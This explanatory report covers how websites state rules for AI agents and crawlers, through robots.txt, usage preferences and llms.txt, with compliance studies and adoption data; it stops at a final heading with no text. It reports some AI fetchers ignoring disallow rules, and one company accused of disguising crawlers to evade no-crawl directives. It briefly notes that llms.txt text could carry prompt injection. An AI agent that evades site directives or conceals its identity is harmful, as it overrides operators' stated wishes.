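# Machine-readable conduct rules for AI agents on websites, and the problem of fragmentation

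## What a website may want to tell an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for a user on websites or online services. For example, an agent could book two seats for Saturday's play by opening the theatre's site, reading the listings, choosing a performance, filling in the form and paying. The site operator, the person or organisation that runs the site and sets its rules, may welcome all, some or none of these actions. A conduct rule states what an agent may, must or must not do on a site, and it is machine-readable if software can find and interpret it without a person's help. The best-known file of rules for automated visitors, robots.txt, dates from 1994 and is meant for crawlers. Most other proposals for machine-readable rules have appeared since 2024, and nobody has settled how they should work together.

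### Agents, crawlers and people

A crawler automatically fetches many pages to build a search index or a training set, and no user is waiting for any particular page. An agent visits because somebody wants something done now. *Your site, your rules*, written by Lee and Becker in July 2026 for Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, makes roughly this distinction. It sorts AI visitors by purpose into search, training and agents. The agents include simpler programs, usually called user-triggered fetchers, that fetch a page because a user's request called for it, as when a chatbot opens a link to answer a question. Google does the reverse and lists Google-Agent, which navigates sites and performs actions at a user's request, among its user-triggered fetchers. These labels matter less than whether a program can only read pages, as a fetcher does, or can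 also click, post and pay, as an agent can.

Akamai, which also filters web traffic, reasoned that programs triggered by people should make fewer requests while people sleep. It found that requests from ChatGPT's fetcher do fall during each region's night.

Telling an agent from a person with a browser is harder. As Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) explains, a server sees the visitor's network address, the set-up of the connection and whatever the visitor's software sends, such as the program's name. The server can add a few observations of its own, such as the time. None of this shows whether a person or an agent is using the browser, or what happens to a page after the server sends it. Some agents fetch the raw data without displaying the page, so nobody sees the adverts. Others use an ordinary copy of Chrome and look much like their user.

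Operators have reasons to try anyway. If a service can handle 100 requests a second and receives 200, it has to drop some, and its operator would rather not drop those from customers. Cloudflare also mentions ad fraud, fake accounts, bulk copying of data and automated actions on a user's behalf. Advertising probably divides sites most sharply. Lee and Becker treat an advert as a sign that the operator meant a person to see the page. For that reason, Cloudflare's new default for domains that join from 15 September 2026 blocks agents and training crawlers on pages with adverts but admits search crawlers.

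A theatre, by contrast, earns its money from tickets, so an agent that buys one is as good as any other customer. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file that lists permitted actions. Marro and colleagues expect it to appeal to sites of this sort, such as shops, booking systems and documentation archives, and much less to sites that depend on human attention.

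Cloudflare argues that sites should judge visitors by their behaviour rather than by whether they are bots or humans. It sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand. This is persuasive for load and fraud, where the requests themselves cause the harm. It is less persuasive for rules that depend on whether a person is present. An advert that only software loads is worth nothing to the advertiser, and requiring a human to approve a payment makes no sense when a human is already making it.

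The AI agents that website operators are writing rules for make up a small but fast-growing share of web traffic. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the security firm Human Security's 2026 report, says that traffic from agents and agent-driven browsers grew rapidly during 2025 but was still a tiny percentage of the total. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* announced in mid-2026 that "agent traffic" had crossed a threshold, with more than half of internet traffic now non-human, and The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* put the share of web requests at about 57%. Both of these figures cover every kind of bot, including search crawlers that have been around for decades.

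### Three kinds of rule

Suppose a theatre sells tickets online and wants five rules to hold on its site:

1. Search engines may index the listings.
2. Nobody may use any page to train a model.
3. Agents may look up seats, at most ten requests a minute.
4. A person must confirm before an agent pays.
5. Agents must use the ticket interface for software where there is one.

The interface in the fifth rule is an API, which lets a program request seats and prices and receive structured data instead of clicking through pages designed for people.

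An *access rule* governs which pages a program may fetch. A *usage preference* concerns what anyone may do with the content afterwards, such as training a model on it. An *interaction rule* covers actions on a page or service, such as clicking, posting or paying. It can include how often an agent may act, whose approval it needs and which interface it may use. The theatre's second rule is a usage preference, and the last three are interaction rules.

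The first rule involves both access and use, because a search engine's crawler has to fetch the listings and then store them in an index. The distinction matters because some crawlers serve more than one purpose. Lee and Becker class Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot as crawlers that gather pages for both search and training, and by Cloudflare's count such mixed-use crawlers make up over 36% of crawler activity. An access rule can only let Googlebot in or keep it out. Cloudflare's policy since September is to apply the most restrictive setting that fits, so a theatre that tells Cloudflare to block training, and does not opt out of the change, also blocks Googlebot, contrary to its first rule. Only a usage preference can express "index this but do not train on it", and the theatre then depends on the crawler's owner to respect it.

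Agents create a new need for rules about interaction. Marro and colleagues give two examples. A travel assistant may check seat availability but may not pay without human approval, and an accessibility checker may open menus and form fields but may not submit anything. They found no standard way to express either policy, so many operators must either block all automated visitors or build an elaborate login system for them.

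The three kinds also differ in what the operator can see afterwards. The theatre's server log records both forbidden fetches and excessive seat look-ups. Training leaves no record on the theatre's side because it happens on somebody else's machines, perhaps months later.

### Stating, identifying and enforcing

Stating a rule, identifying the visitor and enforcing the rule are separate tasks, and writing a rule down does not make anyone follow it. *Stating* a rule means publishing it where software will look for it. *Identifying* the visitor means working out which program is visiting and who is responsible for it. *Enforcing* the rule means preventing or deterring breaches by refusing requests, slowing them down or going to court.

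Several of the designs deliberately keep these jobs separate. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on AI usage preferences called AIPREF. The group's charter, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, puts technical enforcement and authentication out of scope. Marro and colleagues also leave enforcement out of their file, arguing that small sites could not afford to run it and that enforcement techniques will keep changing while the meaning of a permission should stay the same. This separation has a drawback, which the theatre's third and fourth rules illustrate.

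The theatre can publish "ten requests a minute" in a single line, but to apply the limit it has to know which requests belong together. A network address is a poor guide, because many people may share one. Cloudflare describes a server that guesses whether an address is shared. If each visitor may send ten requests a second and an address seems to serve several people, the server might allow that address a hundred. Agents make the guess harder. If 500 people send the same company's agent to look for seats on the morning a popular show goes on sale, the theatre may receive 5,000 requests a minute from that company's machines even though every user is within the limit. If the limit applies to the company instead, all 500 people have to share ten requests a minute. Better identification alone would not solve this problem, because the theatre's rule leaves open whether the limit applies to each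 user or to the company.

Identifying the agent may not be enough to enforce the fourth rule. Even if the theatre knows exactly which agent is at the checkout, it can receive the same payment request whether or not a person approved it. The theatre could add its own check, such as a code sent by text message, but an agent with access to the user's messages could read that too. In practice, the rule depends on the agent developer, the company or person that builds the agent and decides which rules it follows.

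The reverse failure, enforcing a rule without stating it, is already common. A firewall that returns "Forbidden" doesn't tell an agent what the operator would have accepted. Marro and colleagues' main complaint about such tools is that they can keep visitors out but cannot coordinate with those who would have complied.

A single company can do all three jobs. Cloudflare adds usage preferences to the robots.txt files of customers who ask it to manage them, and it keeps a database of known bots. It says it will withdraw "Verified" status from any bot it catches abusing the signals, after which its network no longer admits that bot. Lee and Becker call this "a deterrent with teeth", and they are probably right, given Cloudflare's share of the web. But this arrangement also lets a private company decide who has broken the rules.

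### Fragmentation

Fragmentation means several overlapping or incompatible ways of stating rules, with no agreed order of precedence. A large number of files does not cause it by itself. If the theatre puts its crawling rules in one file, its training preference in a second and a description of its ticket interface in a third, an agent developer who reads all three will find no contradiction, because each file covers a different subject. Marro and colleagues likewise describe a separate use for each existing mechanism: robots.txt for crawling, other formats for data use, and others again for structured access, payment or blocking.

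Their own scheme doesn't divide the rules neatly, because it has two entries for data use, AIPREF and a proposed file called ai.txt. They also discuss TDMRep, another format for the same purpose. Cloudflare has Content Signals, a line in robots.txt that can refuse AI training. The theatre could therefore put its second rule in any of four places. Suppose its current manager forbids training in one of them, while a web designer who left two years ago allowed it in another. A developer who finds both has no agreed way to tell which one counts, and one who prefers the permissive answer has an excuse to choose it. The AIPREF charter does call for a standard method of reconciling multiple expressions of preference.

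Overlap sometimes does less damage. The theatre's fifth rule requires agents to find the ticket interface, and a site can advertise an interface in several places. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* (Jesus and Morrison) describes two files, each at a well-known location, a fixed address under /.well-known/ where software can look for it. One is an API Catalog, which lists a site's interfaces. The other is a draft "server card" for sites that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI models to call outside tools. Marro and colleagues' file has a field for the same information. If two of these disagree, the agent can try both addresses and see which one responds, but it has no such test for a disagreement about training.

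For now, much of the overlap between formats is theoretical. Jesus and Morrison report a Cloudflare scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, after filtering out types of site that agents have little reason to visit. It found robots.txt on 78% of the sites, mostly written for search crawlers, and AI usage preferences expressed as Content Signals on 4%. API Catalogs and server cards together appeared on fewer than 15 sites. With so few of these files published, they cannot contradict each other very often. The bigger problem at present is that operators who want to state a rule and developers must each guess which format the other group will end up using.

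### Where rules come from

Rules for agents arise by three routes: companies adopt them, standards bodies agree on them, or regulators and courts impose them.

Companies can set rules quickly. Cloudflare announced its new defaults on 1 July 2026 and they took effect on 15 September, as Lacsina reported in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*. An agent developer can move even faster, since it can change what its own agent obeys without asking anyone. But a company's rules apply only to its own products and customers, and they tend to suit the company. Cloudflare, for example, sells bot management, and its preferred rules create demand for it.

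Standards bodies are slower and more open. Anyone may submit a working document, called an Internet-Draft, to the IETF. According to the IETF's guide for newcomers, if a working group adopts the draft, anyone can help revise it in public until the chairs judge that there is rough consensus, which depends on arguments and never on a vote. Under *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), the Internet Engineering Steering Group then invites comments from anyone and decides whether to publish the document as a Proposed Standard. It can later raise the document to Internet Standard once independent implementations work together in wide use.

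A draft has "no formal status" until the steering group approves it, according to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page. A file format described in a draft may have the support of a whole working group or of only one author. Adherence is voluntary even for a finished standard.

Regulators and courts can bind developers who don't want to comply. They can decide that a site's refusal has legal force, or that a user's permission is not enough to override it. But their authority ends at their own borders. A law that tells developers to respect machine-readable refusals also achieves little until someone defines the format of a refusal, and legislators will usually have to adopt that definition from a company or a standards body.

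## robots.txt: a rule for crawlers applied to agents

A robots.txt file is a text file at the top level of a website that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch. Martijn Koster, then at the British software company Nexor, proposed it in February 1994, after early crawlers had overwhelmed servers with rapid requests. According to Rijo's *Explaining robots.txt* (2026), its design was agreed on a mailing list about robots on 30 June 1994. The original text described the arrangement as "not enforced by anybody".

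For the next 25 years the file was an informal convention, and programmers interpreted its details differently. Google and Koster submitted a draft to the IETF in 2019, and the IETF published the result in September 2022 as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022). It kept the 1994 rules and added instructions for errors, caching and file size. The rules do not technically block a crawler that ignores them, and the RFC states that they "are not a form of access authorization".

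### How a crawler reads the file

The theatre from the previous section might publish this:

```
User-agent: *
Crawl-delay: 6
Disallow: /book/
Allow: /book/seats

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The file has two groups, each with one or more "User-agent" lines followed by rules. The name on a User-agent line is a product token. The crawler's owner chooses this token and should also include it in the identification the crawler sends with each request. The asterisk stands for every crawler not named in another group.

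A crawler first looks for groups that name it, ignoring capitals, and merges them if there are several. It uses the asterisk group only if no group names it, and if there is no asterisk group either, no rules apply. People get this wrong because a named group replaces the general one instead of adding to it. GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, obeys only the second group here. If the theatre later gave Microsoft's Bingbot its own group with one extra rule, Bingbot would stop following the booking rules unless the theatre copied them into the new group.

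The crawler then compares the address it wants with the paths in its group. Bingbot may fetch /listings/saturday because no rule matches it, but not /book/pay, which matches the Disallow rule for /book/. The address /book/seats matches both rules, and the Allow rule applies because its path is longer, at eleven characters to six. If the paths are the same length, the Allow rule should also apply. Paths can contain wildcards, so "Disallow: /*.pdf$" covers every address that ends in .pdf.

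If the server returns a "not found" error for robots.txt, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If it returns a server error, the crawler must assume the whole site is off limits, although after a long period, such as 30 days, it may treat the file as missing. A crawler may keep a copy of the file but should not use it for more than 24 hours unless the server is unreachable.

Each subdomain needs its own robots.txt file, so the one above would not cover a separate ticket site on a "tickets" subdomain. The file is also public, and Koster and colleagues warn that listing a path reveals it to anyone who looks. They recommend protecting sensitive pages with a security measure such as a login.

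### Which of the theatre's rules fit

The theatre's first rule, that search engines may index the listings, is easy to express in robots.txt, although strictly speaking the file controls fetching rather than indexing. Rijo cites Google's John Mueller, who explained in 2024 that Google may still index the address of a blocked page if other sites link to it.

A robots.txt file can only partly express the second rule, that nobody may train on any page. The theatre can refuse the training crawlers it knows by name, but an asterisk group with "Disallow: /" would shut out search engines too. Google-Extended, a name no crawler uses, lets a site admit Googlebot for search and still refuse AI training, which makes it a usage preference written as an access rule. A proposed shared opt-out would let the theatre refuse training without listing crawlers by name, at least for companies that honour it.

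The third rule, "Crawl-delay: 6", means a crawler should wait six seconds between requests, or make at most ten a minute. The standard has never included Crawl-delay. Google ignores it, while Bing and Anthropic support it.

Robots.txt cannot express the fourth rule, because it can allow or block the payment page but cannot make access depend on a person's confirmation. The file above blocks the page, which sensibly keeps crawlers out of half-finished bookings, but an agent that obeyed the same line could look up seats and not buy them. The theatre could write a separate group for every agent it welcomes, but the file would then allow those agents to pay without anyone's approval. Robots.txt also cannot express the fifth rule, which requires agents to use the ticket interface.

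### Does a fetch for a user count?

The closed payment page matters only if agents follow robots.txt. Koster and colleagues define crawlers as "automated clients" and give search engines as an example. An agent is automated too, but a person has asked it to visit. Kozak (2024) suggested in *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* that clarifying the word "crawler" would be a reasonable place to start, or that agents might need separate rules. Meanwhile, the main developers have made conflicting decisions about whether robots.txt applies to their agents.

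OpenAI gives sites separate controls for GPTBot, which collects training data, and OAI-SearchBot, which supports search in ChatGPT. A third program, ChatGPT-User, opens pages when a user's question calls for them. OpenAI writes that because a user initiates these visits, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Until December 2025, its documentation applied the file to all three programs. An operator cannot tell from "may not" whether a particular refusal will work, although PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* interpreted the change as meaning that ChatGPT-User will ignore the file.

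Google's ordinary crawlers, including Googlebot, always respect robots.txt when they crawl automatically. Google says its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore" it because a user requested the fetch. These fetchers include Google Read Aloud, which turns a page into speech, and, since March 2026, Google-Agent. Elsewhere Google describes fetchers as programs that typically make a single request for a user, which fits Read Aloud well but fits agents such as Google-Agent poorly.

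Anthropic takes the opposite position on fetching. All three of its bots honour robots.txt, including Claude-User, which retrieves pages in response to users' questions. If the theatre disallows Claude-User, Claude cannot fetch its listings for someone who asks what is on. Anthropic also promises that its bots will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out software. These promises concern crawlers and fetchers. Anthropic refers site owners to a separate page for Claude-Agent, the name for browsers that it hosts so that Claude can complete tasks.

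Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, takes the same position as Google. It says Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt because a user asked for the page, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

Perplexity defended this position in 2025 during a dispute with Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* accused the company of changing its crawlers' names and networks to hide their activity, and argued that crawlers should be transparent and follow a site's directives. In a post quoted in Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet*, Perplexity replied that user-driven agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific". As Fast Company Middle East summarised the argument, a site that would show a page to a person should also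 show it to a bot acting for that person.

This argument has some merit. Web browsers do not consult robots.txt, and it would be strange if a rule written to keep out search engines also stopped someone who needs a page read aloud from getting it. Many files also contain little about agents. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey of 11,100 leading landing pages, found that only 30.7% name specific bots and that most rely on the asterisk alone. The theatre's ban on /book/ is good evidence of what it wants from crawlers, but only weak evidence about a customer's assistant.

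That defence fails once a site names the fetcher. An operator who writes "User-agent: ChatGPT-User" and "Disallow: /" is clearly barring that program, and Search Engine Journal reports that more sites disallow ChatGPT-User than any other AI bot of its kind. A developer could ignore rules under "User-agent: *" and still obey rules that name its program. Google's AdsBot, which checks the pages that adverts lead to, already works in roughly this way. Neither OpenAI nor Google promises to obey such named rules when fetching pages for users.

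The comparison with a single human reader also has limits. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) logged visits to 36 websites run by their university. ChatGPT-User visited a third as often as Googlebot (3,029 times against 9,103) but downloaded more data (0.98 gigabytes against 0.85). In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out that a page fetched to answer a question could also reach a training set if the company trains on its users' chats.

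### What the bots do

Liu and colleagues tested compliance in a study published at the 2025 ACM Internet Measurement Conference. They built two small websites, one whose robots.txt disallowed every crawler with an asterisk and one whose robots.txt disallowed AI crawlers by name. Over six months, nine AI crawlers visited, and seven obeyed, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, fetched the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once, though nobody had asked it to, and did not fetch the file.

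The researchers also sent assistants to the sites in November 2024. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant both read robots.txt and stopped. Apps in ChatGPT's store, which retrieve pages through other companies' software, did much worse. Liu and colleagues examined the 5,000 most popular apps and identified 23 fetchers behind them. One fetched the file and obeyed it, another tried to but had a bug, a third usually skipped the file, and the remaining 20 never requested it. The test of ChatGPT's own fetcher is now out of date, since OpenAI changed its documentation a year later. The result for small developers is probably more useful, because it suggests that many had never considered the file.

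Kim and colleagues tested how bots react when the rules change. On one busy site, they put up four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first was the site's usual, permissive file. The second specified a 30-second delay between requests, the third allowed access to only one directory, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. Eight bots, including Googlebot and Bingbot, were exempt from the last two versions. For the delay, the researchers measured the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the fourth version, they measured the share of a bot's requests that were for robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to fetch.

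| Bot | 30-second delay | One directory open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Averaged over categories of bot, compliance fell from 62% for the delay to 31% for the single directory and 26% for the closed site. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. The evidence for this is weaker than the figures suggest, because many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before the rule was introduced, and a bot that made only one request counted as compliant. The differences between companies are more informative. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bots stayed out of the closed site completely, while Bytespider hardly changed its behaviour. Applebot obeyed the files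 in Liu and colleagues' study but mostly ignored those in Kim and colleagues' study, and there is no obvious explanation.

Some apparent violations may come from impostors, since any program can identify itself as "Googlebot". Kim and colleagues looked for requests from networks that a bot rarely uses. They found signs of impersonation for 18 bots, but usually in only a handful of requests per bot. For Googlebot, 33 of 9,103 requests came from such networks.

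They also found that fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked robots.txt at least once a week. A bot passed only if it fetched the file in every week-long period, so an assistant would apparently fail if no user sent it to the site for a week. A crawler that visits daily but failed the test would be working from an old copy of the rules.

### Two widely quoted figures

TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) has more recent data, from the first half of the year. According to Search Engine Journal, it found that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached addresses that European sites had disallowed in robots.txt. The violations were concentrated in a few programs. ChatGPT-User fetched forbidden pages from nearly half of the European sites that refused it by name, and the shares for Bytespider and Youbot were similar. TollBit monitors bots for publishers and sells AI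 companies licensed access to the publishers' pages, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

"Ignored" is a slightly loaded word, because TollBit counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the developer's stated policy. The figure therefore includes visits that OpenAI considers exempt. The count can also make obscure bots look more compliant than better-known ones. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* points out that a fetcher cannot break a rule that nobody has written for it, and only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

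The sample is also narrow. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* puts it at 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. TollBit found that AI bots ignored the median European site's instructions nearly three times as often as the median North American site's. Cloudflare and the security firm DataDome told Digiday that their own data do not show the same regional gap in scraping, though neither measured whether bots obeyed robots.txt. The 13.26% in TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) and the later 15% do not establish a slow rise, because the first is a share of requests by all AI bots and the second, as reported, is a share of page fetchers.

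The other figure looks much worse. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a count by ScalePost, a company that tracks how publishers appear in AI products. Over 30 days, crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly 1 billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties, and only 0.15% of those requests were for robots.txt.

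This figure doesn't measure how often the crawlers disobeyed robots.txt, or even how often they failed to check it. A crawler can fetch the file once and apply it to every page it requests from that site for the next 24 hours. If it reads the file each morning and then collects 1,000 permitted pages, it complies, and robots.txt makes up 0.1% of its requests. ScalePost's percentage works out at about 1.5 million fetches of the file, or somewhat under 1,000 per property per day. That could be enough for every crawler from all four companies to stay up to date, but one crawler could also have made nearly all of those fetches while others made none. To measure compliance, ScalePost would have to count requests for disallowed pages, as Liu's and Kim's teams did.

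### Why it spread without a law

Robots.txt became nearly universal even though there was no penalty for ignoring it. According to Google, about half a billion websites relied on it by 2019. It spread partly because it takes little effort to use. An operator can write a useful file in two lines, and a crawler can comply by making one small extra request a day.

Both sides also gained from robots.txt. Sites could keep crawlers from wasting server capacity on some pages and still receive visitors from search results. Search engines avoided collecting useless pages, and they had good reason not to provoke the sites whose content they needed.

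AI companies give many sites less in return for crawling them. Digiday reports that, in TollBit's data, European publishers received one human visit from an AI app for every 179 visits by AI bots. Many operators have responded by using robots.txt to block AI crawlers. Rijo notes that 35.7% of the 1,000 largest websites blocked GPTBot by August 2024, up from 5% when OpenAI introduced it a year earlier. However, news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers and Wharton cited by PPC Land.

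Agent developers also have less reason to comply with robots.txt than search engines did. A search engine can leave out one page without anyone noticing, but a user who asks for a particular page and gets a refusal is likely to blame the assistant. The theatre is in a better position than a newspaper because both it and the agent's developer benefit when a booking goes through. They need to agree on how the agent should book, and robots.txt has no syntax for that.

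## llms.txt: a reading list that is often mistaken for a rulebook

A theatre that wants agents to use its ticket interface must first tell them that the interface exists. In */llms.txt*, Jeremy Howard (2024), co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed a file that could do this. His broader aim was to help large language models (the "LLMs" of the file's name) read websites built for people. Web pages surround their text with menus, adverts and code, and most sites are too long for a model to read at once. He suggested that site owners pick out the important parts, since they know their own material best.

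Under the proposal, a site publishes a short guide called llms.txt, which Jesus and Morrison describe as "a structured reading list". It also publishes clean copies of its useful pages for the guide to link to. Both use Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. The theatre's guide might look like this:

```
# Riverside Theatre

> A 400-seat theatre that sells tickets online until an hour before each show.

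To look up seats or book, please use the ticket interface listed below.

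## Visiting

- [Listings](https://theatre.example/listings.md): Dates, times and prices
- [Access](https://theatre.example/access.md): Step-free seats, captioned shows

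## Booking

- [Ticket interface](https://theatre.example/api.md): How software can request seats

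## Optional

- [History](https://theatre.example/history.md): The building since 1911
```

Howard requires only the title on the first line. A summary, free text and lists of links may follow, in that order, and each link may have a note. An agent that is short of context space can skip the links in the "Optional" section.

### Version 2

An agent that follows a search result usually lands on a single page, and the original proposal gave it no standard way to get from there to the guide. Prisma, which makes database software, dealt with this by adding a pointer to llms.txt on every page of its documentation. Howard's *The /llms.txt file, v2*, published on 10 August 2026, offers a general method called link relations. With its listings page, the theatre's server could send this line:

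```
Link: </listings.md>; rel="alternate"; type="text/markdown", </llms.txt>; rel="describedby"
```

The first link leads to the Markdown copy of the page, and the second to the llms.txt file that covers the page. The theatre could also put both links in the page's HTML.

A site can have several llms.txt files, and under version 2 each one covers the addresses under its directory. The theatre's youth programme could publish its own at /youth/llms.txt, and an agent reading about youth classes should use that one. Howard decided against putting the file in /.well-known/ because that directory exists only at the top level of a site, and many authors control just one directory on a shared host.

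In *Changes* (2026), his notes on the revision, Howard also drops a tool that combined the linked pages into one long text for a model. He now expects agents to search the guide and fetch only the pages they need. Search Engine Journal reports that the new version is still open for feedback, so the syntax could change.

### Why it cannot state the theatre's rules

Howard points out that robots.txt deals with access, while an agent consults llms.txt when it needs information for a user. His format has no field for permissions, prohibitions or limits, so it cannot express the theatre's ban on training, its limit of ten requests a minute or its requirement that a person confirm each payment. It can help with the fifth rule by pointing agents to the ticket interface, but it cannot require them to use it.

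The theatre could still write "Ask the user before paying" in the free text, and a language model that read the sentence might comply. But the format gives that sentence no more authority than any other text on the site. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents treat the file's text and links as untrusted data, since an attacker could use them for prompt injection. An agent built on this advice would not treat the theatre's sentence as an instruction. The paper also recommends that agents get confirmation before consequential actions, but as a rule set by the agent's developer, not by the site.

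Many site owners have nevertheless used the file to state rules. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives much of the public web, collected 584,107 files that contained text. Its *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found policy language, such as rate limits and copyright notices, in 6.59% of them. Most of these policies were in ordinary prose, but several hundred files used robots.txt syntax or structured permission blocks. At about 137,000 other addresses, the server returned the site's robots.txt file.

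Because of this confusion, publishers may fail to block crawlers they meant to block. Thirty-two of the llms.txt files refused access to CCBot, Common Crawl's own crawler. Common Crawl then checked those sites' robots.txt files and could read 31 of them. None blocked CCBot entirely, although eleven blocked a few paths. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt but does not treat llms.txt as a control on access, so it says publishers who write opt-outs in llms.txt "have not opted out."

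### How many sites publish it

Estimates of adoption vary widely because researchers have studied very different groups of sites. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) covers all 137,210 domains that used Ahrefs' web analytics and had visitors in May 2026. Linehan works for Ahrefs, which sells tools for search engine optimisation (SEO), or helping sites appear in search results. After excluding error pages and files that were really HTML, she found an llms.txt file on about 38,000 domains, or 28%. She calls this an upper bound, since Ahrefs' customers know more about technology and SEO than most site owners.

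Common Crawl requested llms.txt at about 4.9 million addresses, and 11.72% returned a text file. It drew nearly all of these addresses at random, but only from sites it had recently fetched successfully. It also left out responses that servers labelled as HTML, some of which may have been real llms.txt files.

A third count, by the company Originality.ai, is more useful for measuring growth. It tracks more than 3 million websites, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the number with an llms.txt file rose roughly ninefold, from 4,088 in June 2025 to 36,120 in May 2026. The later figure is still only about 1% of the sites.

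Many of the files would not help an agent much. Common Crawl found that 49.90% had the full structure of title, summary and lists of links, though Howard requires only the title, which about 98% of the files had. More seriously, 22.56% contained no links in the expected format, so they gave an agent nothing further to read. Files from the WordPress plugin All in One SEO had the opposite problem, with a median of 138 links, closer to a full index than a selection.

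### Who reads it

Linehan also found that 97% of the files received no requests in May 2026. The other 3%, on about 1,100 domains, received roughly 22,000 requests in total, or about 20 each.

| Who requested the files | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| SEO audit tools | 21.7% |
| Unidentified programs | 14.9% |
| General web crawlers | 13.1% |
| Tools that score, catalogue or study such files | 12.1% |
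| Tools that record which technology a site uses | 11.6% |
| AI agents and services that support them | 10.5% |
| AI training crawlers | 5.3% |
| People | 4% |
| Link previews in chat and social apps | 2.9% |
| AI assistants answering a user | 2.5% |
| AI search and retrieval bots | 1.1% |

Ahrefs' own crawlers made about half of the requests from SEO audit tools. Bots that retrieve pages for AI search products made only 233 requests across the whole sample. Even these counts may overstate the use of llms.txt, because a program can fetch a file without using it. Linehan also found that AI bots never requested an llms.txt file from a site that lacked one, which suggests that they fetch the file only after something has led them to it.

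Howard is more optimistic. In *Changes* he writes that coding agents, which write software and often consult its documentation, use the files "reliably", but he gives no figures. Linehan's results do not rule this out, because her sample covers all kinds of sites and she did not test whether agents request the file more often from sites with software documentation. Her data give his claim some support, since Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requested the files more often than any AI assistant or retrieval bot did.

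The best evidence in Howard's favour comes from Mintlify, a company that hosts software documentation. Shah describes a test in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each answered five questions about each of 20 documentation sites, three times in each of four formats, for a total of 2,400 runs. In two of the formats, the agents saw only ordinary web pages or plain Markdown, and they often guessed at addresses that did not exist. In the other two, each Markdown page either linked to llms.txt or included its full text. Yang (2026) reports that showing agents the file cut their error rate by almost 90%. Mintlify generates llms.txt files for its customers, so it benefits from this result, but it is plausible that an agent with a list of real addresses has less need to guess.

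Agents seem much less likely to find the file unaided. Qian and colleagues cite a test by Borysenko in which 15 tools never requested llms.txt in 45 trials. But Borysenko gave each tool the exact address of a page, so the tools had little need for a guide.

Evil Martians' *Which AI actually reads your site?* (2026) provides a more natural test, although it covers only one site. The software consultancy logged 593 requests for its llms.txt file and a longer companion file in September and October 2026. Named AI assistants made 47 of these requests, including 43 by Claude Code. Claude Code made almost 37,000 requests to the site in the same two months. Reading a guide once could inform many later page visits, but 43 requests is still very few for an agent that visits the site hundreds of times a day.

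In 88% of its requests, Claude Code got a Markdown version by asking the server for one through content negotiation, a standard web feature. It could do this at a page's normal address, without consulting llms.txt. Redocly's *llms.txt is still overhyped* describes a similar pattern at another documentation company, where agents read the Markdown copies many times more often than the index that links to them.

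This evidence supports "reliably" for coding agents that someone has directed to the file, but not for coding agents acting by default. It is also unclear how much of this applies to the theatre, whose customers would send agents to buy tickets, not to look up programming instructions.

### Google's position

Google Search does not use llms.txt. In May 2026, Google published a guide to appearing in its AI search features and listed the file among the things that site owners could ignore. It added a note on 15 June after questions from the community, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. In the note, quoted in Schwartz's *Google says LLMS.txt files won’t harm or help your search rankings*, Google says that owners may keep such files for other services but that "Google Search ignores them". Googlebot fetched llms.txt files about 900 times in Linehan's sample, but it routinely fetches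 any address it discovers.

Google's Chrome team gives different advice. Its page-testing tool, Lighthouse, now checks for llms.txt, and the documentation for that check, Google's *llms.txt*, advises site owners to create the file. It warns that agents may otherwise spend longer working out a site's structure. The check flags a server error but marks a missing file as "Not Applicable".

The two positions are compatible because one concerns search results and the other concerns agents. When asked about the apparent contradiction, Google's John Mueller said the file was "not done for search" and called it a "temporary crutch" for AI coding tools, according to Linehan. Even so, a site owner who finds the file on a Google checklist could reasonably assume that Google rewards it.

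### How it spread without many readers

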